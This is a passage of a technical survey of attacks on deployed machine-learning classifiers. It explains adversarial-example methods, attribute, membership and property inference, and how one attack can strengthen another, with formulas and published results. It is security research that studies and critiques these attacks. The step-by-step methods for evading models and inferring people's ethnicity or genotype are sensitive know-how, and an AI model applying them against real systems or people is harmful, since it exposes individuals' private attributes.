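# Combining adversarial examples with attribute inference against deployed machine learning models

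## Adversarial examples and attribute inference, each on its own

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. Researchers call the use of such inputs evasion. In attribute inference, an attacker uses a model to learn a sensitive fact that a person did not disclose, such as their ethnicity or a genetic marker. This harms the privacy of people whose data the model was trained on or processes, but doesn't change the model's answers. Both attacks are aimed at a target model, meaning a trained model already in use.

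Researchers have mostly studied adversarial examples and attribute inference separately. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when an attacker uses one attack, the support attack, to strengthen another, the primary attack. Whether that works depends a good deal on what each attack requires.

With black-box access, an attacker sends inputs and sees only the model's answers. With white-box access, the attacker also sees the parameters and the values inside the network. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's output, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) complain that "black-box" has been used both for services that return only a label and for services that return a full gradient for every input, which can be nearly as useful as the parameters. Most privacy attackers also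 need an auxiliary dataset, which is data they already hold and use to prepare the attack.

### Finding an adversarial example

The attacker adds a change δ to an original input x, whose correct class is y. To keep the altered input x + δ close to x, the attacker requires ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for some small ε. Within that limit, the attacker tries to make the loss as large as possible. The loss is the number that training reduces, and it is large when the model gives y a low score.

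The bars around δ stand for a norm, a measure of length. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so limiting it restricts how far any pixel value in a photograph can move. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, and "perturbation size" usually refers to this norm.

The model divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. An adversarial example lies across the boundary from x. Some attackers accept any perturbation within the limit ε that crosses the boundary, while others look for the smallest one because its size is the distance from x to the boundary. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) note in *Square Attack* that methods looking for the smallest perturbation need significantly more queries.

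With white-box access, the attacker can follow the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step and outputs x + ε · sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L) )

Here Π moves the result back within the permitted distance from x whenever a step leaves it. PGD may not reach the highest loss available, because the loss surface has many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than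 PGD.

An attacker who sees only class scores can find adversarial examples by random search. The method of Andriushchenko and colleagues tracks the gap between the score of the correct class and the best score among the others. Its L∞ version starts by laying thin vertical stripes over the image. It then repeatedly picks a square patch at a random position, shifts the patch's colours to the edge of what ε permits, and sends the result to the model, keeping the change only if the gap narrows. The patches shrink on a fixed schedule, and the search stops once the predicted class changes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind. It also gets past defences that only hide or distort the gradient, because it never uses the gradient.

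Attackers with even less information can use decision-based attacks, which need only the predicted label, or transfer attacks, which build the adversarial example on a substitute model and then use it against the target. The substitute can be a copy that the attacker trains on the target's outputs, a process called model extraction. None of these attacks requires the attacker to know anything about the people in the training data.

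### Three attacks that share a name

The terminology of attribute inference is inconsistent. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists papers that call it model inversion, which in computer vision means reconstructing training images, and papers that merge it with property inference, which concerns whole datasets. Even when attribute inference is defined narrowly as learning a sensitive attribute of one person or record, the literature contains three procedures with quite different requirements for the attacker.

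One kind of attribute inference recovers a missing input field from the model's prediction. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, tried this on models that set the dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. A linear regression predicts the dose from a patient's genotype, age, height, weight, race and other medication. The attacker knows the patient's dose and tries to infer the genotype from it using the model.

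It does so by brute force. The attacker writes down every complete patient record that agrees with the known fields and feeds each to the model. Each record then gets a weight, and the weights of all records with the same genotype add up to that genotype's score:

score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x′)) · ∏ pᵢ(x′ᵢ), summed over records x′ with genotype g

The factor π(y, f(x′)) is the probability that the true dose is y when the model outputs f(x′), and the product multiplies the population frequencies of the fields' values. The attacker guesses the genotype with the highest score. The product treats the fields as independent, which they are not, but this is the least committal assumption available to an attacker who knows only those frequencies.

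This attack has many requirements: the patient's stable dose, some demographic data, black-box access to the model, the frequency of each value and the model's error statistics. But medical papers often publish the frequencies and error statistics, and a patient's dose is not hard to find out.

For VKORC1, the attack guessed the genotype with up to 58 percent accuracy, against 36 percent for always guessing the most common variant. A regression trained specifically to predict the genotype was only about 5 points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common variant was right 75 percent of the time, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built regression was more accurate. So a model leaks an attribute only where its output depends on that attribute in a way the attacker can exploit. The attack on VKORC1 was also about 3 points more accurate for the 2,644 patients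 in the training data than for 853 patients outside it. That gap is statistically significant but small, and most of the leak came from the general relation between gene and dose.

A different procedure infers the attribute from an embedding, the list of numbers that represents an input in one of a network's inner layers. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) consider services that split a model between a phone and a server. The phone computes the first layers and sends only the embedding to the server, supposedly to protect the photograph. The attacker sees only this embedding.

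The attacker needs an auxiliary dataset of inputs labeled with the sensitive attribute, and a way to run them through the network's early layers. The attacker trains a small classifier to predict the attribute from the resulting embeddings, then applies it to the victim's embedding. The auxiliary data need not come from the same source as the victim's input. In the experiments it was half the size of the training set, which is generous to the attacker. Liu and colleagues classify this as a white-box attack because the attacker needs the network's internal values.

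Song and Shmatikov trained a network to tell men from women in UTKFace, a set of some 23,000 face photographs, and then used its embeddings to predict race. Their classifier was right 62.18 percent of the time, compared with 42.52 percent for always guessing the most common race. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the data, so the network had not learned race as a proxy for gender. Even when the network was trained on faces of a single race, its embeddings predicted race almost as well, with accuracy between 60.81 and 61.99 percent. On another face dataset, they used a gender classifier's embeddings to identify the individual among 500 people 33.65 percent of the time, compared with 1.42 percent for the best blind guess. The word "overlearning" in the paper's title refers to networks' tendency to learn features that their training task does not require.

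Censoring the embeddings by training the gender network against a simulated attacker reduced race inference to 53.28 percent and barely lowered gender accuracy. The researchers then trained a transformation to undo the censoring, which raised race inference back to 59.38 percent.

The remaining procedure uses confidence scores. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) describes a version in which the attacker knows the record's true class and every field except the sensitive one. The attacker queries the model with each possible value of that field. If only one value leads the model to predict the true class, the attacker guesses that value. This step needs only predicted labels, and a label-only attack builds on it. If several values produce the true class, the attacker chooses the one with the highest confidence. If none do, the attacker chooses the one with the lowest confidence,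 on the assumption that the model's confidence in a wrong prediction should be lowest when the sensitive value is correct.

This resembles the warfarin attack but needs no population frequencies, which is a weakness. In other versions, the attacker collects the target model's scores for auxiliary records whose sensitive attribute is known, then trains a classifier to predict the attribute from those scores. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (2022) points out that such classifiers do badly when one value is much more common than the other, because the default cut-off of 0.5 is poorly placed. *Dikaios* (2022) fixes this by choosing the cut-off on the auxiliary data.

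### Membership, property and shadow models

Combined attacks often use two other kinds of inference as intermediate steps. Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training set. Property inference, also called distribution inference, estimates a statistic of the whole training set, such as the share of women in it.

Both attacks require examples for which the attacker knows the truth, and the target's owner will not supply them. The attacker therefore usually trains a shadow model to imitate the target's behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe the standard methods. For membership inference, the attacker splits an auxiliary dataset in two and trains a shadow model on one half. Knowing which records are members of the shadow model's training set, the attacker trains a second classifier to distinguish the shadow model's outputs on those records from its outputs on all others.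 The attacker then applies this classifier to the target's outputs.

For property inference, the attacker trains many shadow models on data with different known proportions of a group, such as 30, 50 or 70 percent women. The attacker sends every shadow model the same queries and trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from each model's combined outputs. The attacker then sends those queries to the target and applies the classifier to its outputs. Black-box access is enough, although in practice attackers often also assume they know the target's architecture.

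An attacker can also use membership inference to infer a missing attribute. The attacker fills in the record with each possible value and tests which version was in the training set.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people have one value of an attribute and 200 have another. Always guessing the common value gives 80 percent accuracy without revealing anything about any individual. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing the accuracy for each value separately and averaging the results. Here, the accuracy is 100 percent for the 800 and zero for the 200, so the balanced accuracy is 50 percent.

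An attack that is right for 70 percent of each group has a raw accuracy of 70 percent, ten points below the blind guess, yet it finds 140 of the 200 people with the rare value, while the blind guess finds none. Its balanced accuracy is also 70 percent. It wrongly flags 240 people in the majority, so only 37 percent of the 380 people it flags have the rare value. This percentage is the positive predictive value, and it may matter most to someone compiling a list of targets.

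Fredrikson and colleagues had already warned in 2014 that accuracy overstates an attack's success when one value of the attribute is much more common than the others, and they reported a second measure that blind guessing cannot raise. On that measure, the attack on CYP2C9 did slightly better than chance, which was not apparent from the accuracy figures.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. Oksuz and colleagues insist that an attack that uses explanations should be compared with the same attacker, with the same data, minus the explanations. Similarly, it makes sense to compare any attack on a model with what that attacker could have guessed without the model. Much of the attribute inference literature does poorly on this test.

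### Is it only imputation?

Statisticians have filled gaps in survey data since the 1970s by using correlations between fields, a practice called imputation. Someone's occupation, age and native country are correlated with their race whether or not anyone has trained a model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compares the published black-box attacks with a neural network that imputed the sensitive attribute without access to the target model.

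The experiments used two large datasets, one of US census records and one of Texas hospital stays. For race in the census data, guessing the most common value was right 78 percent of the time, and imputation was right 82 percent of the time. The confidence-score attack from *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* was right only 6 percent of the time because it ignores how common each value is. Multiplying a similar attack's scores by the imputed probabilities raised accuracy to 83 percent, but nearly all of that accuracy came from the imputation. Results for ethnicity in the hospital data were similar.

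They considered average accuracy the wrong measure, so they also tested a harder task, in which an attacker had to identify 100 Hispanic patients among 10,000 hospital patients, about 28 percent of whom were Hispanic. The figures below show the fraction of those 100 picks that were correct. Both attacks on the model also use the imputation.

| Auxiliary records held by the attacker | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
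|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Black-box attack plus imputation | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| White-box attack plus imputation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

An attacker with 5,000 records gains almost nothing from the model. With 50 records, imputation is worse than picking people at random, but the white-box attack is still correct half the time. That attack finds the ten neurons whose activity correlates best with the sensitive value and uses their output as a score. The black-box gains are mostly within the margin of error.

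So the objection holds for black-box attackers who already have plenty of data, as earlier papers assumed. It fails for white-box attackers with little data, who can use the model in place of the dataset they lack. Jayaraman and Evans also found records on which imputation and the white-box attack disagreed. On average, imputation labeled about 76 hospital patients as non-Hispanic whom the white-box attack strongly predicted to be Hispanic, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. An attacker without the model would have missed those people. Researchers have since studied this unevenness in its own right. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025), for example, examines attacks that target the records and groups a model exposes most.

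Researchers also disagree about what counts as a leak. Some hold that learning only general facts about a population from a model is science and violates nobody's privacy. Jayaraman and Evans reply that this is fair only if the attacker already knew those facts. If an attacker uses a model trained on private hospital data to learn how to guess patients' ethnicity, the guesses hurt those patients whether or not they count as a leak. They hurt people outside the training data equally, so withholding one's own record is no protection.

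Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues had reached a similarly sceptical result using membership inference in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2021). In datasets of shopping and location records, they hid 15 yes-or-no fields per record, leaving 32,768 possible completions, and used membership inference attacks to try to pick out the true one. They scored each attack by how much more often it succeeded for people in the training set than for people outside it. The difference was under 0.007 on every dataset, even where membership inference itself worked well.

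This is because membership attacks can tell a training record from a very different one, but struggle to tell it from a near neighbour. On the location data, the attack separated members from non-members tolerably well when they differed in ten fields, but performed close to chance when they differed in one to three. Attribute inference depends on telling such similar records apart, and Zhao and colleagues prove that it must fail otherwise. Inferring approximate values was easier, with an advantage of up to 0.16.

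This result is limited in two ways. First, subtracting the success rate for outsiders removes everything an attacker learns from the model about the general population, which is the leak that worries Jayaraman and Evans. Second, the result applies only to classifiers. An attacker on a regression model knows an exact number, such as a warfarin dose, rather than only a class, and Zhao and colleagues use this difference to explain why earlier attacks on regression models had succeeded.

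How far the objection applies to the other two procedures depends on what the attacker starts with. The 36 percent baseline in the warfarin study comes from overall genotype frequencies. It is a weak baseline, because an attacker with data linking genotype to race could probably beat it without a dosing model. Song and Shmatikov's attacker sees no part of the victim's input and so has nothing to impute from, which makes the majority guess a fair comparison. But if the attacker already holds the photograph, as in the version that Liu and colleagues define, the comparison should be a classifier trained directly on the auxiliary photographs, since the photograph itself may show the person's race.

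In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) doubts that privacy attacks in general pose much of a threat, for reasons that have more to do with the data than the models. Suppose Alice finds a training record that matches everything she knows about her neighbour Neil. Unless the training set covers the entire population, the record may belong to somebody else with the same age, job and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If several records match and their incomes differ, she has not learned Neil's income either. Training sets rarely cover the entire population, and sensitive attributes usually vary. Domingo-Ferrer also cites a review of membership attacks in which none was at once reliable, practical to run and effective against an accurate model that had not memorised its training data.

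These are good reasons to distrust claims of certainty about a named individual. They matter less when an attacker only needs to be right more often than chance. A list that is half right, where chance would make it 28 percent right, is useful for many harmful purposes. Domingo-Ferrer is similarly unworried by property inference, because the share of women in a dataset reveals nothing private about any one of them. That is mostly true when property inference is the attacker's final goal. Liu and colleagues, however, use it as a support attack to help an attacker prepare the data for attribute inference, where a statistic that is harmless alone can still be useful.

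## What each attack produces and what the other needs

A successful evasion attack produces altered inputs that cross the decision boundary, along with the size of each perturbation. Attribute inference produces guesses about people. It isn't obvious that either output helps with the other attack. Two research teams have tried to work out in general which attacks can help which. Liu and colleagues sort combinations by the stage at which one attack helps the other, while a security group at Aalto University starts from what an attacker needs to know.

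### When the help arrives

Liu and colleagues divide an attack into preparation, execution and evaluation. During preparation, the attacker gathers data, chooses an algorithm and may train shadow models. During execution, the attacker queries the target model and collects its outputs. During evaluation, the attacker checks the results and corrects them. An attacker can add a support attack at any of these stages, and the team built four combinations of attacks.

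| Support attack | Primary attack | Stage | What the support attack contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property inference | Attribute inference | Preparation | The attribute's share in the training data, used to balance the auxiliary dataset |
| Adversarial examples | Membership inference | Execution | The perturbation size for each record, as an extra clue |
| Adversarial examples | Property inference | Execution | The perturbation sizes for a whole set of queries, as an extra clue |
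| Property inference | Membership inference | Evaluation | A correction that favours records resembling most of the training set |

The table has no row in which adversarial examples directly support attribute inference. It has no row for the reverse either, because adversarial examples appear only as the support attack and attribute inference only as the primary one. Liu and colleagues connected the two indirectly by using adversarial examples to improve property inference, and then property inference to improve attribute inference.

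The stages are useful for describing a combination but don't help much in predicting whether it will work. Knowing that the attacker assembles data in the preparation stage of attribute inference, for example, isn't enough to determine whether adversarial examples would be good data to use. The stages are also hard to separate, because in both combinations at the execution stage, the attacker has to compute perturbation sizes for the auxiliary records before training the attack's classifier, which looks a lot like preparation.

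Liu and colleagues leave out attacks on the training process because they assume an attacker who takes no part in training. They also leave out model extraction because, they say, it essentially turns a black-box model into a white-box one. That omission is significant here because both evasion and attribute inference could use a copied model.

### Matching outputs to needs

Aalto SSG's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) presents a rule for predicting whether one attack will help another. The group had already reasoned in much the same way about defences, and Aalto SSG's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) describes that earlier work on how protecting a model against one risk changes its exposure to others. Part of the new rule deals with poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, but a model already in use is past that point. For attacks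 on a finished model, the rule uses four factors:

- the quality of the auxiliary data, including any overlap with the training set
- how closely the auxiliary data match the training data in distribution
- how closely the shadow model matches the target in function, meaning that it gives the same outputs
- how closely the shadow model matches the target in architecture

For each attack, the group searched the literature for the factors that a successful attack improves and those that make the attack more effective. The table below also includes data reconstruction, in which an attacker recovers training records from a model.

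| Attack | Success improves | The attack works better with |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Auxiliary data | All four factors, if the attacker uses a substitute model |
| Attribute inference | Match in distribution | All four factors |
| Membership inference | Auxiliary data | All four factors |
| Property inference | Match in distribution | Auxiliary data, function, architecture |
| Data reconstruction | Auxiliary data | All four factors |
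| Model extraction | Function, architecture | Auxiliary data, match in distribution |

The rule compares the middle entry for the support attack with the last entry for the primary attack. If both list the same factor and more of it helps the primary attack, the combination has potential. If more of it harms the primary attack, the combination probably won't work. If the entries share no factor, the rule makes no prediction.

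### From adversarial examples to attribute inference

Evasion improves the auxiliary data, and attribute inference works better with good auxiliary data, so by the rule, evasion can help attribute inference. The proposed mechanism is that adversarial examples help locate the target's decision boundary. An ordinary photograph often lies well inside the region for its class, so its label gives little information about where that region ends. A photograph and its adversarial example lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary, so the boundary must pass between them. A shadow model trained on many such pairs, with the target's labels, should have nearly the same boundary as the target. The attacker can then use this shadow model to prepare attribute inference.

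The last step is the weak point, because most published attribute inference procedures don't use a shadow model. The warfarin attack and the confidence-score attack query the target directly, and the attack on embeddings uses the target's own early layers. A shadow model is useful mainly to an attacker who fills in each possible value of the unknown attribute and runs a membership test, or who can make few queries and wants to practise offline.

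Adversarial examples also have drawbacks as auxiliary data for this purpose. An altered photograph of a woman still shows the same woman, so it adds no new person to the dataset, and the attacker must already know her ethnicity to label it. Altered inputs may differ from natural ones in ways that make the auxiliary data less like the training data. Adding them could then improve one factor and worsen another, and the rule doesn't specify how to weigh the two.

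### From attribute inference to adversarial examples

In the opposite direction, the attacker runs attribute inference on many records and counts the results to estimate how common each value is in the training data. The attacker adjusts the auxiliary dataset to match, trains a substitute model on it and builds adversarial examples on the substitute. If the adjustment makes the substitute more similar to the target, more of those examples should also fool the target.

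Counting guesses gives a poor estimate unless the attacker corrects for errors. Let p be the true share of people with the sensitive value, s the fraction of them whom the attack flags, and f the fraction of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The share of people flagged is then

q = s · p + f · (1 − p), which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f)

When 20 percent of people have the rare value, the earlier attack that is right for 70 percent of each group flags 38 percent of everyone, nearly double the true share. The formula recovers the true share: (0.38 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.20. But the attacker has to know s and f, and a weak attack magnifies any error. If the attack is right for only 55 percent of each group, an error of one percentage point in q moves the estimate of p by ten points.

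A more basic difficulty is the Aalto group's assumption that the attacker runs attribute inference on a random sample of the training records. An attacker who holds such a sample, complete except for one field, already knows how the other fields are distributed and has little left to learn. The attacker could also use property inference to estimate the missing attribute's share directly, although that usually requires training many shadow models.

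An attacker who can read the target's embeddings has white-box access, so they can follow the gradient on the target itself without building a substitute. Only an attacker with black-box access needs a substitute, and Jayaraman and Evans found that black-box attribute inference is mostly imputation. An estimate built from imputed values would largely repeat what the auxiliary dataset already implied, so the attacker would learn little about the target's training data.

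Both direct links are therefore conjectures. The Aalto group marks both as having potential but found no prior work on either, or on attribute inference supporting any other attack. The group tested five new combinations, which included neither direct link. Those tests used attribute inference only as a primary attack, with data reconstruction supporting it.

Liu and colleagues' indirect chain doesn't fill this gap. It consists of two links that the Aalto group counts as established, largely because Liu and colleagues had tested them. The chain's adversarial examples affect only the estimate of the attribute's share, and the attribute inference attack never uses them.

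### What the attacker already knows

One attack helps another only if it supplies something the primary attacker lacks. The Aalto group therefore refined its rule to exclude every factor the primary attacker already has before looking for a shared factor.

An attacker with white-box access already has the target model's function and architecture, so extracting a copy would be pointless. A copy is of some use to an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, though less than to one who knows neither. Similarly, an attacker whose auxiliary dataset contains the whole training set gains nothing from attacks that reveal training records or their distribution. Partial overlap between the two datasets reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it.

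In a combination, a support attacker produces more useful results when it knows more, but a better-informed primary attacker has less use for those results, even though it may do very well.

The group treats evasion as a source of data, and says that an attacker whose data overlap fully with the training set does not need evasion. By the same reasoning, an attacker with white-box access should not need evasion for attribute inference either, at least by the proposed route. The adversarial examples were meant to make a shadow model behave like the target, and this attacker already has the target. Many of the stronger attribute inference attacks require white-box access, so the proposed combination should not help them.

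Jayaraman and Evans's experiments support the general idea, since access to the model helped attackers most when they had little data of their own. The experiments measured the value of that access, not of a support attack, but the pattern is what we would expect from the refined rule.

This suggests that a direct link would be most worth testing for an attacker who has black-box access, little auxiliary data and some reason to train a shadow model. This case is narrower than "an attacker who can do both". It is also harder, because an attacker with few labelled records also has few people's photographs to alter.

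### One attacker or two

Liu and colleagues consider a single attacker who can use several attacks. Aalto SSG describes two attackers with different aims, one of whom passes results to the other. It cites cybercrime markets and cryptocurrency pump-and-dump schemes, where criminals share resources, and suggests that people attacking machine learning models have similar reasons to sell information or split costs. These analogies with other crimes show a motive for trading, but they don't show that anyone already trades adversarial examples or inferred attributes.

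Whether the two attacks come from one attacker or two matters because a single attacker can use the same access for both. If that attacker can read the target's embeddings to infer ethnicity, the same access provides gradients for evasion, so neither attack depends much on the other's results. When there are two attackers, one may have access that the other lacks. For example, a contractor with access to a face classifier's parameters could estimate the make-up of its training set and sell the estimate to an outsider who sees only labels.

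But the contractor could also sell finished adversarial examples or the model's parameters, and either would be worth far more to someone who wants to evade the model. Selling distribution estimates makes sense only if the contractor can't or won't provide those. A trade in the other direction is easier to imagine, because someone who has already paid for thousands of queries to evade a model has a set of inputs near its decision boundary and can pass them on at almost no cost.

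The Aalto group also expects the gains to grow if the attackers work in rounds, with the first adjusting to the second's results. For attribute inference, this requires knowing which guesses were right. The attacker can check that for auxiliary records, but usually not for the people whose attributes they want to infer.

### Does a shared factor mean a useful gain?

The Aalto group's rule rarely excludes a combination, so the group's conclusion that it explains known combinations and accurately predicts new ones is less impressive than it sounds. Six attacks on a finished model make thirty ordered pairs, and the group marks all thirty as having potential. Nearly every attack benefits from nearly every factor, so the others can use whatever one attack yields. One of the thirty pairs doesn't follow from the rule. The group marks attribute inference as able to help property inference, but the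 only factor that attribute inference improves isn't listed among those that property inference benefits from.

Twelve of the thirty pairs had prior work behind them. The group tested four of the other eighteen, and all four showed a gain, as predicted, though a rule that always predicted a gain would have done just as well. The group's one negative prediction was that poisoning would make a model harder to copy. The copies did get worse, but on one of the two datasets even the lowest level of poisoning cut the target's own accuracy from 62 to 34 percent, so it is hard to say how much this confirms the prediction.

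The rule also explains earlier work less precisely than it appears to. Four of the twelve pairs with prior work rest on experiments by Liu and colleagues, and the Aalto group explains these four by better auxiliary data and better shadow models. But Liu and colleagues gave the perturbation sizes to the attack's classifier as an extra input, and never trained shadow models on adversarial examples. They also used the attribute's share to balance the auxiliary dataset, whereas under the rule the attacker makes that dataset resemble the training data. Stretching "better auxiliary data" to cover all of this would make the factor cover almost anything an attacker might learn.

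Membership inference can succeed, and produce information that seems relevant, without helping attribute inference. The Aalto group marks membership inference as able to help attribute inference and lists the study by Zhao and colleagues among the prior work. In that study, exact attribute inference failed even where membership inference worked well, and even on heavily overfitted models, which fit their training records much better than new ones. This result doesn't refute the Aalto group's prediction, because the group has a different mechanism in mind, in which the attacker adds the discovered training records to the auxiliary data.

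More information can even weaken an attack. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments in which an attacker inferred race or sex from explanations of a model's output. Adding the model's predictions to the explanations did not consistently help, and sometimes made the attack less effective. In one of the Aalto group's own tests, replacing part of the auxiliary data with reconstructed training records improved membership inference, but the gain shrank beyond a certain point. The group suspects that errors in the reconstructions accumulate.

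The Aalto group proposes to judge a chain of attacks by applying the rule to each link in turn, but a chain can pass at every link even if its first attack adds almost nothing to the final result. The chain from adversarial examples through property inference to attribute inference should work by this method. Liu and colleagues found that it beat attribute inference alone, but it performed about as well as property inference and attribute inference without the adversarial examples.

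The rule, which its designers call a heuristic built on correlations, therefore helps identify where to look but doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain. Measuring the gain requires another baseline in addition to guessing without the model, because the support attack uses queries. An attacker who uses 10,000 queries to find adversarial examples could instead have collected the target's outputs for 10,000 ordinary records, and might have trained a better shadow model with them.

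## Using the size of a perturbation to learn about the training data

The one tested chain from adversarial examples to attribute inference begins by using adversarial examples to improve property inference. The attacker builds an adversarial example only because the size of its perturbation measures how far the original image lies from the decision boundary. Researchers developed this technique for membership inference against models that return just a label, without a confidence score.

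### Distance as a substitute for confidence

Models tend to be more confident about their own training records than about new ones. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, explain why distance can stand in for confidence. A logistic regression computes w·x + b and converts it into a probability h(x) with a fixed function σ. The distance from x to the decision boundary is then

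distance = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖ = σ⁻¹(h(x)) / ‖w‖

Because ‖w‖ is the same for every record, distance and confidence rank the records identically. An attacker who finds the smallest adversarial perturbation in effect recovers the hidden score. Deep networks behave almost linearly close to the data, so the team expected roughly the same relationship there.

The attack uses HopSkipJump, a decision-based method that starts from an image the model already puts in another class and moves along the boundary towards the original. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the final distance exceeds a threshold chosen on a shadow model. Misclassified records get a distance of zero. The attack took about 2,500 queries per record, which would have cost about 25 cents.

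*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) compared the distances directly on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On the most overfitted model, changing the label of a training image took an average L2 perturbation of 1.0755, compared with 0.1102 for other images. Models with more training data overfitted less, and smaller perturbations were enough to change their labels. Because HopSkipJump only approximates the distance, Li and Zhang also estimated a lower bound by adding random noise. The average bound was larger for training images in 23 of 24 models, though sometimes by very little.

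Some of this difference comes from misclassified images. An attacker could simply guess "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly. If half the test records are members, this guess has an accuracy of

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

On CIFAR100, a similar collection with 100 classes, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that this guess was right 83.5 percent of the time. The distance attack reached 88.0 percent, and an attack using full confidence scores reached 88.1 percent. Distance worked almost as well as the scores, but both attacks beat the guess, which takes one query, by less than five percentage points.

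*Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu, 2023) repeats the test using only correctly classified images. It reports the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. Removing the misclassified images lowered the AUC from 0.822 to 0.727 on an overfitted CIFAR10 model, and from 0.698 to 0.629 on a model with more training data.

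### Easy images and unstable measurements

A clear photograph of a truck may lie far from the decision boundary whether or not the model trained on it. An attacker who applies one distance threshold to all images will therefore flag easy non-members and miss difficult members. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes the same problem for confidence scores, where easy non-members cause many false positives. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) examined the 4.4 percent of CIFAR10 images that a distance attack ranked as most likely to be members, and found that 39 percent of them were non-members.

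The measurements are also unreliable. Xu ran HopSkipJump ten times on each of 200 images and got stable distances for only about half of them, largely because the result depends on the class of the random starting image. Using too few queries can also reverse which of two images appears closer to the boundary. In one example from *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a member appeared closer than a non-member after 500 queries (0.426 against 0.570) but farther away after 1,000 (0.490 against 0.109).

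Later attacks mostly correct for how easy each image is. Xu subtracts the average distance of slightly shifted copies of an image from the image's own distance. Combined with a more stable search, this raised the AUC on correctly classified CIFAR10 images from 0.629 to 0.715. Li and colleagues measure how far an image can move towards a plain white picture before its label changes, which takes 5 to 50 queries. They compare that distance with the same image's distances on shadow models that never trained on it.

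Peng and colleagues use a single query to the target model to infer whether it trained on a given image. They first train substitute models on 25,000 auxiliary images that do not include the given image, then use the substitutes to build a perturbation just large enough to fool models that never trained on it. If the target still labels the perturbed image correctly, they guess that it trained on the image. On CIFAR10, 96.2 percent of the images they flagged were in the training data, compared with at most 71.4 percent for earlier label-only attacks, but at that setting they found only 5 percent of all training images.

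Some services provide counterfactual explanations, which show a user a nearby input that would have received a different label. The distance between that input and the original is an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, so the attacker does not have to measure it separately. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) used these explanations, and others that approximate the model locally, to infer membership with one query per record. Success rates reached 0.95, after calibration on as few as about 30 records whose membership the attacker knew.

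A single distance is therefore weak evidence about a single record. Measurement errors affect property inference less because the attacker can combine distances from many images, which partly cancels the errors out.

### The experimental setup

Liu and colleagues used three image collections. Each image has a class, which the target model predicts, and a second property. In property inference, the attacker tries to recover this second property's share in the training data. The same property is the sensitive attribute in their attribute inference experiments.

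| Dataset | Images used | Classes | Second property |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 202,599 faces | Four combinations of high cheekbones and wearing a necktie | Arched eyebrows |
| CIFAR10 | 60,000 small photographs | Ten kinds of animal or vehicle | Animal or not |
| Places | 60,000 photographs | Twenty kinds of scene | Indoor or outdoor |

They trained three standard image networks, DenseNet121, ResNet18 and VGG19, on each collection. Training stopped after 100 passes through the data, or earlier if training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by more than 25 points.

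Each collection was large enough to split into four parts, for training and testing both the target and the shadow models. The attacker's shadow data therefore come from the same distribution as the target's training data, an assumption that is generous to the attacker. In some membership inference experiments, the attacker instead has part of the target's actual training set. Property inference also uses a separate set of query images that no model trains on. The target models' training data had a 2:8 split of the second property for property inference and a 5:5 split for the other attacks. For attribute inference, the attacker trains a small network on embeddings from the target's second-to-last layer.

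Liu and colleagues add adversarial examples to an attack by perturbing each image until its predicted label changes, then giving the L2 length of the perturbation to the attack's classifier as an extra input. They use Square Attack, the random search described earlier, for black-box access and PGD for white-box access. The length helped the attack more than the perturbation itself did.

Unlike the label-only attackers, this attacker already sees the model's scores. In a logistic regression, the distance to the decision boundary would add no information to those scores, so any gain from measuring it must come from the ways a deep network differs from a logistic regression.

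### Gains in membership inference

For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, with black-box access and a shadow model, adding the distances raised the attack's accuracy from 0.664 to 0.851. The network's training accuracy was 0.896 and its test accuracy 0.677, so guessing "member" for every correctly classified image would score about 0.61. The original attack beat that guess by 5 points and the combined attack by 24. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on CelebA to its classes, each of which combines two yes-or-no attributes, so noise that flips either attribute changes the class.

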